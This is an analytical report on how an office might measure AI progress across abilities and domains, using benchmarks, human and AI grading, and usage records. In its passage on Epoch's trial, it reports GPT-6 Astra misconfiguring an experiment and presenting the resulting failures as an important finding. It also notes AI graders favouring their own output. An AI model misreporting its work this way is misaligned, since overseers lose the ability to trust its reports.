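*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the bottleneck and offsetting rules on 1,040 planning problems. A two-ability bottleneck model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a single-ability model and a two-ability offsetting model. However, the offsetting model gave both abilities equal weight on every problem, which reduced them to a single total, so it could hardly have done better than the single-ability model. A fairer comparison would let some problems depend more on one ability than on the other. The four-ability version of the ECI allows this. Its developers kept offsetting because their bottleneck version never converged, though their data were very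 sparse.

The two kinds of model are also hard to tell apart from their skill estimates. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites earlier work in which both kinds gave similar estimates, even when the simulated answers came from a bottleneck model. The office may therefore be able to rank AI models without knowing which rule is right, but it can't predict how much better planning will raise success on whole jobs.

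A more direct way to find a bottleneck is to help a model with individual steps and see which ones it needs help with to finish. *STaD* (2026) looks for the smallest set of such steps. In its tests, arithmetic on durations was a major bottleneck for some small models and a minor one for another. Many failures occurred when models had to combine skills they could use separately. In such cases, multiplying separate test results would overestimate success, because it assumes that each skill works as well within a job as by itself.

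### AISI's indicators of progress

AISI has listed the limitations that keep AI from automating most cognitive work. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with its research unit. They chose eight indicators of progress and assessed the evidence for each as of September 2025. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary published in October 2025, groups the limitations under six headings.

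| Limitation | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software; signs in a model's reasoning that it is keeping itself on task |
| Complex environments | Field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Better results on long chains of reasoning and on tests for false statements |
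| Adaptability | Better use of long conversations; models that update themselves from experience in real use |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct; papers in leading journals |

An apparently small improvement in reliability can matter in many subjects. If a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of jobs. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%, though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

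AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that larger language models trained in broadly the current way will be enough to automate most cognitive work. It acknowledges that the list of barriers doesn't represent the full range of opinion. Experts who expect a new approach to be necessary might have named others.

The list is also now out of date in some fields but not others. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, so a lack of original insight is no longer a general barrier there. But AI did poorly when METR had it design new evaluations. An office with one indicator for original insight would have to average these results or choose between them.

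For this reason, the office shouldn't tie a fixed response to any one of these indicators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) has its own table of general abilities to monitor. It warns against treating them as automatic "trip wires" and recommends using them to structure regular assessments instead.

### Does a rising floor make dangerous spikes likelier?

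Morris and colleagues argue that observers should track a model's floor, meaning the general level of ability below its spikes, because complex harmful acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires reasoning as well as specialist knowledge. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, since it makes specialized capabilities easier to develop, but they don't test this prediction.

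The safety report example supports part of the argument. If a harmful task needs an ability that is currently weak, improving that ability can greatly increase the chance of success. But a narrow capability can also advance while a system's other abilities stay weak, as AlphaGo's skill at Go did. The argument works better for long, varied operations than for a single mathematical advance in code-breaking.

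How the office measures the floor also matters. In the workplace study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning actions, far above the next best system's 2.37. Object permanence remained among Gemini's weakest abilities, so an office that defined the floor as a model's lowest score could have missed most of this advance in planning. Planning seems far more relevant to a cyberattack than object permanence.

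AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers some indirect support for the idea that general ability drives dangerous capabilities. AISI found rapid improvement in every domain it tested, and success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. But developers might instead have put more computing power and training into all of these domains at once.

A better test would check whether rises in the floor come before spikes. The office could measure general abilities in each new model, then record whether the developer's next model spikes in a dangerous domain. Suppose it tracks 40 models this way, and spikes follow six of the 20 with the largest rises in the floor but only two of the other 20. If rises in the floor were unrelated to spikes, a difference at least that large would still occur about 24% of the time. A single office is therefore unlikely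 to settle the question soon, and Morris and colleagues themselves warn that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor.

### What general scores miss

The bottleneck can also be knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model plans well enough 80% of the time and uses tools well enough 90% of the time, but knows enough chemistry only 30% of the time. It completes 22% of the safety reports. If training on specialist chemistry data raises that 30% to 90%, the model completes 65% of the reports, even though its planning score hasn't changed.

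Tools can have a similar effect. Connecting a model to a good database of chemical reactions might improve its work in chemistry but not in law. Morris and colleagues compare models without tools with people without tools, but they note that tools could change the results substantially.

A high planning score rarely shows in which subject planning will matter. Even "planning" may be too broad a label, because Huang and colleagues found two separate abilities in their planning problems. Models became better at judging whether an action is possible and what it would change when they were larger or reasoned for longer. They improved much less at working out which situations a plan can reach and which steps it can't avoid. The study tested only openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not share this weakness.

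Arda and colleagues also tested how well skills learned from some benchmarks carry over to others. They left two benchmarks out of the training data, then used the estimated skills to choose which model should answer each question. One was a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles that needed skills similar to those in the training data. The chosen models got 47.0% right, about the same as always using the strongest model (46.7%). The other tested whether models follow detailed instructions, and 13 of its skills appeared nowhere else. There the chosen models got 41.0% right, worse than choosing models at random (43.7%) and far below the strongest model (73.1%).

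They also found that on 38% of test questions, at least one small model succeeded where the strongest model failed. The strongest model failed on only about 38.4% of the questions, so some small model succeeded on nearly every question the strongest model missed. With so many small models in the sample, lucky guesses probably explain a good part of this, which makes the result weaker evidence that specialized strengths are very common than it seems.

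### A grid of abilities and subjects

The office can track both abilities and subjects by putting abilities in the rows of a grid and subjects in the columns, then testing some of the combinations and estimating the others. In this invented example, each number is the percentage of tasks that a model completes, and numbers in parentheses are estimates.

| | Software | Chemistry | Law | Logistics |
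|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 81 | 72 | 54 | 45 |
| Error correction | 63 | (56) | (42) | (35) |
| Learning during a task | 45 | (40) | (30) | (25) |
| Planning | 36 | (32) | (24) | (20) |

The office has tested seven of the 16 cells. In software, the model succeeds at planning tasks 36/81 as often as at tool-use tasks, which is the row effect for planning. At tool use, it succeeds in law 54/81 as often as in software, which is the column effect for law. If the effects multiply, as the probabilities did in the safety report example, the estimate for planning in law is

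36 × 54 ÷ 81 = 24%

With 100 tasks in each tested cell, the 95% margin is about ±8 points, roughly the same as for a direct test with 100 tasks. A grid with R rows and C columns needs at least R + C − 1 tests, so 27 well-placed tests could provide estimates for all 160 combinations of eight abilities and 20 subjects.

These estimates assume that no ability behaves unusually in a particular subject. Statisticians call such an exception an interaction, because neither the row nor the column explains it. Suppose a developer trains a model on years of law firms' case records, and its success at planning in law rises to 60%. If nothing else changes, all seven tests give the same results as before, and the office still estimates 24%. The 8-point margin doesn't account for this error, because it covers only chance variation in the seven tests.

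The office can improve the design by testing two cells in every row and every column. It could test tool use in software and chemistry, error correction in chemistry and law, learning in law and logistics, and planning in logistics and software. That takes eight tests, one more than the minimum, and the extra one makes a check possible. If there is no interaction among the tested cells, multiplying the first result in each of these four pairs should give the same answer as multiplying the second:

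0.81 × 0.56 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.72 × 0.42 × 0.25 × 0.36

Both sides equal 0.027. If the success rate for learning in law were 60% instead of 30%, the left side would be twice the right. But with 100 tasks per cell, chance could make one side about twice the other. With 400 tasks per cell, chance would rarely make one side more than about 1.4 times the other. Even then, the check would show that there was an interaction but not which cell it was in.

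This design still leaves out planning in law. The office could test the other eight cells in the next quarter, since there are also two of them in each row and column. It would then have tested every combination within six months.

Choosing the right questions can also reduce the number needed to test each model. Arda and colleagues estimated the skills of 200 models that were new to their system. After each answer, the system picked another question that the model seemed to have about an even chance of answering correctly, giving priority to questions that required several skills. Answers to 20 questions chosen this way predicted benchmark scores about as well as answers to 100 random ones, with an average error of 6.1 percentage points.

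This method starts from the typical skills of earlier models and uses the links between those skills to fill gaps. With only 20 answers, an unusual model will tend to look more like its predecessors than it is. That is acceptable for routine comparisons, but it could hide the kind of advance the office most needs to notice. If a combination could lead to serious harm, such as planning in biology, the office should test it directly every quarter, even if the grid's estimate looks reliable.

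## Why measurement gathers where scoring is automatic

The office needs some direct tests to fill in its grid, and it will find far more ready-made tests for software than for law or logistics. The main reason is probably the cost of scoring. A computer can score the model's answer to each of the office's 500 programming problems in seconds by running the code on a few test cases and checking the output. Scoring 500 pieces of legal advice at half an hour each would take a lawyer 250 hours, and the office would have to pay for that again with every new model.

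As Toner pointed out, developers can use the same automatic scoring to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make attempts like the best ones more likely. At one second per attempt, 100 computers could score a million coding attempts in less than three hours. Scoring a million pieces of legal advice would take 250 lawyers a year if they spent half an hour on each.

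Automatic scoring makes a domain easier to measure and also helps AI improve in it. The two effects can strengthen each other, because developers can use a benchmark to see where their model trails its competitors, then train it on similar tasks.

### Where the test questions are

Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks with O\*NET's job families, measuring how many families the benchmarks cover and how many test tasks fall in each. They gave GPT-5 each test task's description and a list of the families, occupations and tasks in O\*NET, and asked it to pick every branch that applied. They did the same with O\*NET's 41 broad work activities. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many nearly alike, so the researchers sampled the large benchmarks five tasks at a time until new batches added little coverage. That left 10,288 tasks to compare with the work of 1,016 US occupations.

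People checked a sample of GPT-5's labels. The main text describes 90 tasks, on which two human annotators and GPT-5 agreed 90.9% of the time for job families and 89.3% for activities. An appendix describes three graduate students checking 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Either way, about one label in ten is open to dispute. Many disputes came from vague descriptions. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or computing.

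The benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%) and 56.5% of the job families. Activities are easier to cover because tasks in many different jobs involve something like getting information. But a single matching task counts as coverage, so the distribution of tasks is more informative. The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a family with 7.6% of US employment. Three other families have very few tasks, although most of their work is digital.

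| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of test items | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The last column multiplies each share by the study's total of 19,179 items. That total is larger than the sample, probably because most tasks belong to more than one family.

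AI agents' lack of bodies can't explain these gaps. Wang and colleagues think they arise because benchmark makers prefer work with clear written instructions and results that are easy to verify. They didn't test this explanation. Benchmark makers also usually know programming much better than law or management, which would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's safety framework is more direct evidence that ease of testing affects what people monitor, since it includes a domain only if a test can closely track its potential for harm.

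In a second study, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) looked at language-model benchmarks in general, sorting 452 public ones into the same 41 activities to help a bank compare models. Seventeen activities had no benchmark, including operating vehicles, coaching, and staffing. Resolving conflicts and negotiating, the activity closest to what the laptop-buying agent had to do, also had none. Processing information and making decisions each had more than 300.

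Hudson found that benchmarks covered 24 activities and Wang and colleagues found 35, probably because they counted differently. Hudson classified whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, while Wang and colleagues classified individual tasks and included some benchmarks for social and physical work. Both studies found few tests of dealing with other people.

Even when a test exists, few developers may run it. Hudson takes this into account by giving each benchmark a weight:

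weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how far apart the ten best recent models score, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is how new the scored models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark that separates the best models very well (0.9) but has scores for few models (0.2), most of them older (0.3), gets a weight of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054.

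This formula reduces the influence of saturated tests. It also gives little weight to specialist tests that few developers run, such as one on compliance with financial rules, a limitation Hudson acknowledges. An office that built its index this way could add tests for neglected domains with almost no effect on the result.

### Whether scoring speeds up progress

The evidence for the training half of the loop is less direct. In October 2026, staff at Epoch AI graded six models by hand on 11 tasks from their own work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. That fits the loop, but the grades measure how good models are at each kind of task, not how fast they are improving. METR's study of optimization problems, most of which a computer can easily score, found no clear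 acceleration.

Training can also raise scores more than it raises ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that developers sometimes train AI systems specifically to score well on a benchmark. Some of the apparent progress in easily scored domains may therefore not carry over to other work in those domains.

### If checkable tasks improve fastest

The office could argue that this bias is useful. If AI improves fastest where a program can check the answers, the existing tests cover the right domains. The three jumps of 2026 described earlier support this argument, because a program can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded, whether a formal proof is valid, and whether rebuilt code compiles into the original bytes.

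Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a result that anyone can check is also easier to notice and believe. If AI had become equally good at mediating family disputes, there might have been nothing definite to report. Decompilation also shows that even when a domain is easy to score, the people whose job is to monitor AI may not be scoring it.

The argument also needs checkable domains to be far more likely to jump ahead. Suppose the eight domains that the office watches, out of its 20, are the ones a program can score. If each is r times as likely to be the fastest as each of the other 12, then

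P(miss) = 12 ÷ (12 + 8r)

An r of 5 gives a 23% chance of missing the fastest domain, and an r of 10 gives 13%. r would have to be 13.5 to get the chance down to 10%. Nobody knows what r is, because measuring it requires growth rates for the domains that lack tests.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about work that no program can score. It measures how much remote work AI can automate, using real freelance projects that include 3D models, animations and interior designs. People judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November announcement of the model.

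Better testing conditions explain part of the early rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that models at first had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The index's developers then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but the top score in February was still only 4%. Most of the increase since then probably comes from better models. That increase doesn't show that AI improved faster at this work than at coding, because the two scores have no common unit.

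### Three ways to improve without a public test

Some of this progress may have spread from domains that a program can score. Wang and colleagues point out that better software skills could help with many other kinds of work. For example, a model can build a 3D object by writing code, so training on programming might help it with product design. In such cases the office's coding scores give some warning of progress elsewhere, but they can't show which domains will benefit or when.

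People can also supply the training signal. Developers show them pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. The second model can then score millions of attempts, even without an objective test of the answers. Extra training worked well in the British persuasion experiments, which shows that models can improve in a domain without a fixed list of correct answers.

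The argument fails most clearly where companies hold private data. A sales firm knows which messages led to orders, and a lender knows which borrowers repaid. These records could serve as automatic scores, so the whole loop could run inside a company without a public benchmark. Specialist training can matter. Hudson cites a 2023 study in which a model adapted to finance did better than larger general models on financial language tasks.

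A company with the right data may still struggle to test every new model. Hudson explains that a bank must first check a model's security, its provider and the terms for handling data, and that the bank's tests go out of date as products and rules change. The office could ask a few large users of AI to share their results, but it would have to expect gaps and delays.

The office should use automatic tests wherever they exist, because they are cheap and cover domains where AI is likely to improve quickly. It should spend most of its grading budget on domains without automatic tests.

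### Extending automatic checks

Automatic scoring can also work outside code and mathematics. The software company Zapier built a benchmark for sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. According to Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench*, the benchmark checks the final state of a company's systems after an agent has worked in them. The agent must find the right customer records, send the right follow-up and update the right systems without breaking anything.

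Someone has to write each check, but after that a new model takes little more work to test than it would on a coding benchmark. These checks suit some qualities better than others. A program can confirm that an email reached the right customer, but would have more trouble deciding whether the email was tactful.

### Paying people to judge

The Remote Labor Index shows what human grading costs. It contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects took an average of 29 hours each. Collecting them was fairly cheap. Brand and Burnham report that freelancers received an average of $41 for an old work sample.

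Grading has to be repeated for every new model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that human evaluators judge every result against the professional's. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the center, says that three people rate each result as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, and the majority decides. A new model's 240 results therefore need 720 ratings. If each rating took 20 minutes, they would take one person 240 hours, or six working weeks.

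Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. That is less reassuring than it sounds when AI fails nearly every project, because evaluators can then agree most of the time without being able to recognize a success. Suppose two evaluators each pass 2.5% of projects at random. They will agree on

0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%

of them. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

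A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With 94.4% agreement, κ is slightly below 0 if 2.5% of projects pass, 0.79 if 16.1% pass and 0.88 if 41.3% pass. These values are rough because the published figure involves the majority vote of three evaluators rather than a single pair. The office would learn more from how often evaluators agree on the projects that at least one of them passed.

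Evaluators can also agree on a wrong judgment. The index's evaluators are instructed to think like a reasonable client, but Brand and Burnham say little is known about how such comparisons work in practice. Evaluators might prefer a result that looks polished to one that a client could use.

The difficulty of scoring still limits what the index covers. Brand and Burnham say the developers chose only projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, which explains why so much of it is multimedia work. The index also leaves out customer service, project management and anything that requires live contact with people, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. An office that added the index would have better evidence on design but still none on negotiation.

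### AI graders with human checks

An AI grader is much cheaper. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and an AI compares each answer with a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the lists are fairly objective. AI grading is riskier for open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

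Even an unbiased grader can badly distort a low success rate. If p is the true rate, s the share of successes that the grader passes, and c the share of failures that it fails, then

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Suppose s and c are both 90%. If AI succeeds on 2.5% of projects, the grader passes 12%, because it wrongly passes a tenth of the many failures. If AI succeeds on 16.1%, the grader passes 23%. A more than sixfold increase in the true success rate would therefore appear as less than a doubling.

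When successes are rare, people can remove most of this error with little work. With 240 projects and a true success rate of 2.5%, the AI grader passes about 29. If people recheck only those 29, they will usually find five or six of the six real successes. At a true rate of 41.3%, they would have to recheck about 103 projects and would still measure a rate of only 37%, because the grader wrongly failed about ten successful projects. The office should therefore also recheck a random sample of the projects the grader failed, and use a larger sample as success becomes more common.

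### Epoch's trial on its own work

An organization can also test AI on work that its staff know well enough to judge. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and testing AI on them repeatedly to track its progress. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried this, AI failed every task.

In the larger October trial, each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating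 the work, because the remaining requirements may be harder.

They also describe an error that an automatic check might not have caught. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities.

In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on the ECI, Epoch's benchmark index.

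But chance can strongly affect the results of a small trial. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the average gap would have a 95% margin of about ±17 points, so a difference the size of November's would be near the limit of what chance could explain.

Dropping tasks can also hide progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If the other 11 tasks average 65%, a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise the average to 68%. The office should record which tasks it retires and when models passed them, because those dates are among the facts its government most wants.

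| Remedy | Work for each new model | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final state | Computer time | Hours | Misses qualities that are hard to define in code |
| AI grader with human checks | Computer time and some rechecking | Days | May prefer AI-written work |
| Comparison with paid freelance work | 720 ratings | Weeks with a small team | Covers only results that people can see or hear |
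| Staff grading their own kind of work | A few grades for each of about 11 tasks | About a week | Few tasks from one workplace |

The delays are estimates, although Epoch published its November results eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out. The last two remedies suit different purposes. The office could run a small hand-graded trial every month to look for large advances, and pay for a set of several hundred projects once or twice a year to measure them more precisely.

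If the office builds a good automatic grader, developers could use it for training, which would speed up progress in the domain it measures. That may be welcome in bookkeeping, but a persuasion grader could help someone train a more manipulative model, so the office should keep that grader private and run the tests itself. In every domain, it should also keep most of its test projects private, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240.

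## Usage records as a sign of advancing domains

People give AI systems millions of tasks a day, and the companies that run those systems keep records of them. The office can't read the conversations, but it can read the usage statistics that companies publish. These statistics are free and could include uses for which nobody has written a test. However, they measure what people ask AI to do, which may differ from what it can do.

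### From a conversation to a statistic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) shows how Anthropic's system for studying conversations, also called Clio, handles several examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asked how to fine-tune a language model, or train it further, using less capacity on GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

Clio normally starts with a random sample of conversations. A model summarizes each one, leaving out private details. In this case, the summary was that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU use during fine-tuning. Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

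The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the summaries into k clusters. It places k center points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and description, and a further check removes any that reveal private information.

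Finally, Clio combines the clusters into broader ones. The GPU question started in a cluster for technical guidance on language models, which was then grouped into a machine learning cluster. At the top level, it fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", along with another user's question about metaphysics. An office that saw only the top level couldn't tell whether use had risen in AI engineering or philosophy.

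Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Even so, errors can distort the figures for a small domain. Suppose there are 20 categories, Clio puts 6% of conversations in a random wrong category, and a domain's true share is 0.5%. Its reported share will be about 0.78%, and 40% of that will be conversations misfiled from other categories. If its true share doubles, its reported share will rise by only 60%.

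In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million Claude conversations to the nearly 20,000 descriptions of work tasks in O\*NET. They arranged the tasks in a tree, and a model chose a branch at each level until it reached a single task. They counted a task as one that people use AI for only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a thousand conversations from one account wouldn't be enough. But minimums like this remove the categories seen only once, which the office would need for a Good-Turing estimate of what its list leaves out.

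OpenAI sorts messages into a fixed list of topics instead. It says version 1.0 of the method for its public dataset samples 100,000 messages a month, adds random noise to protect privacy, and groups rare work activities under "Other". A fixed list makes months easier to compare, but it counts new uses under existing categories. Small categories are also unreliable. If a use rose from 10 sampled messages to 20, chance alone could explain the change, even without the added noise.

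### What the newest records show

OpenAI's first large study was *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. It covered only consumer plans and excluded users under 18, people who had opted out of sharing data for training, and deleted conversations.

The newest data are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. The figures below for writing, advice and coding help come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and the figures for work come from Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

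| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | 2025 study, over about a year | October 2026 data, first to latest |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% to 24% | 34% to 21.4% |
| Practical advice | About 29% throughout | Latest: 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 14% to 24% | Latest: about 20% |
| Technical or coding help | 12% to about 5% | Latest: 4.6% |
| Related to work | 47% to 27% | 51.6% to 32.2% |

The office shouldn't join the two series. They give different figures for writing in July 2024, and Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that information-seeking rose less in the new data than in OpenAI's earlier figures. Comparing the old series' 27% for work in June 2025 with the new series' 32.2% would show a rise that might come only from the change of method.

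OpenAI now publishes figures on ChatGPT use for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). In the United States, making decisions accounted for the largest share of work use, at 21.6%. Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7% (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026).

The newest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, June 2026) samples Claude conversations continuously instead of one week at a time, and its data include April and May. In the chat product and Cowork, an agent for general work, 17% of conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. About a sixth mainly produced code or other technical output.

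Computing and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude usage, compared with 37.2% in data that Handa and colleagues collected in December 2024 and January 2025. The earlier figure came only from chat on individual plans, so part of the fall may reflect a different mix of products.

### Chat, programming interfaces and agents

The same work can appear in records of chat conversations, of companies' software calling a model through a programming interface (API), or of agents carrying out long jobs with little supervision. OpenAI's consumer data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. Coding's small share of ChatGPT messages therefore doesn't show that people rarely use AI for coding.

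Usage trends also depend on the unit counted. According to the June report, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes one human prompt. If people moved 1,000 such posts from chat to Claude Code, the number of user messages would fall from about 13,000 to 1,000, even though AI wrote the same number of posts.

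Scientific use also varies by product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Combining the two would make data analysis appear to grow whenever researchers switched to Claude Code, even if their work stayed the same.

API traffic needs a separate count because one customer's program can send millions of requests without anyone typing them. For agents, hours of work may be a better unit than sessions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. However, a faster agent would log fewer hours for the same job.

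### What moves usage besides capability

Usage can jump while the AI stays the same. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common in Claude conversations as on an average day in May. An office that compared only those two figures might wrongly conclude that Claude had become much worse at tax.

Promotions can also increase the use of a model for coursework or in particular languages without any improvement in the model. In 2026, OpenAI offered students four free months of a paid plan and gave some free users in India, Indonesia and Mexico higher limits for referring others.

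Product launches are harder to interpret, because they often combine a better model with publicity. Images, audio and video reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after a new image generator came out in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The figure doesn't separate people who came for better pictures from people who had just learned that ChatGPT could make them.

The mix of users also changes. People over 35 now send a larger share of messages in almost every country. But Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share fell mainly because existing users increasingly used ChatGPT outside work.

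Company rules and blocked requests can distort usage records in the domains that the office most needs to watch. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for political campaigning, so its records could show little political persuasion however persuasive the model became. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters wrongly flagged some harmless programming questions related to security. If a company blocks such requests, users may give up or go elsewhere, and the domain will look less active than it is. A stronger model may also come with stricter filters, so recorded use could fall as the capability rises.

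### When a share falls and the volume doubles

A domain's share can fall because everything else grew faster. To find the change in volume, the office needs the growth in total use:

growth in volume = growth in total × (new share ÷ old share)

In the 2025 ChatGPT study, technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, while the total number of messages grew more than fivefold. With a factor of exactly 5, the volume grew by

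5 × (5 ÷ 12) = 2.1

So people sent about twice as many messages asking for technical help, even without counting any that had moved to coding agents. The share of messages about work also fell, from 47% to 27%, while their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day.

A doubling in usage for a task doesn't mean that AI has become better at it, since twice as many people might be asking the same easy questions. Anthropic's January 2026 report introduced measures that help to distinguish greater use from greater capability. A model reads each sampled conversation and estimates how complex the task was, what skills it involved, what it was for, how much Claude decided on its own, and whether it succeeded. A combined rise in task length, success and delegation is better evidence of an advance than volume alone.

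Each measure can mislead when used alone. As AI improves, people give it harder work, which can lower its overall success rate. In this invented example, AI gets better at both short and long legal tasks.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90% of tasks, 90% succeed | 50% of tasks, 97% succeed |
| Long tasks | 10% of tasks, 20% succeed | 50% of tasks, 60% succeed |
| All tasks | 83% succeed | 78.5% succeed |

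The office would therefore need success rates for each length of task. It should treat these rates with caution because they rely on Claude's assessments of Claude's work, which may be too favorable.

How much users delegate to Claude depends partly on the product they use. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Claude Code sessions more often run on Anthropic's stronger models, but the gap is still 0.26 points among conversations using the mid-range Sonnet models. If users move to Claude Code, average delegation can rise without any model improving, so the office should compare delegation within one product.

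### Whether usage leads or lags

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of when usage rose in each domain and when benchmark scores did, so the evidence on timing is indirect.

Usage is likely to lag behind capability. The public can't use a model until it is released, whereas AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills before release. People also need time to learn what a model can do. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined ChatGPT at the same time sent more messages as the months passed. They attributed this partly to better models and partly to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

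OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. This count is cumulative, so it can never fall, and it would rise even for someone with the same varied interests every month. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that users slowly discovered new uses.

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents said on average that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage records showed for their occupations. This too could mean use trails AI's ability. But people don't all do every task in their occupation, and the survey mostly reached frequent users.

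Usage can be an early sign of an advancing domain because users try things that no tester thought of. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was doing so, to look for risks that its own tests had not anticipated. Decompilation is a better example, because hobbyists were reporting success at it with coding agents in December 2025, six months before Epoch and METR launched their related test of rebuilding programs.

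But the office might not have seen that advance in published usage statistics, which can lag behind what users discover. A single hobbyist's project would have fallen below Anthropic's five-account minimum, and OpenAI would have counted it under the topic of computer programming.

The delay can be long. Suppose a new use starts at one conversation in a million and its share doubles every two months. It would take about eight months to reach 15 in a million, the minimum that Handa and colleagues used, and about 20 months to reach 100 messages in a monthly sample of 100,000. A company searching its full records could notice the use much sooner.

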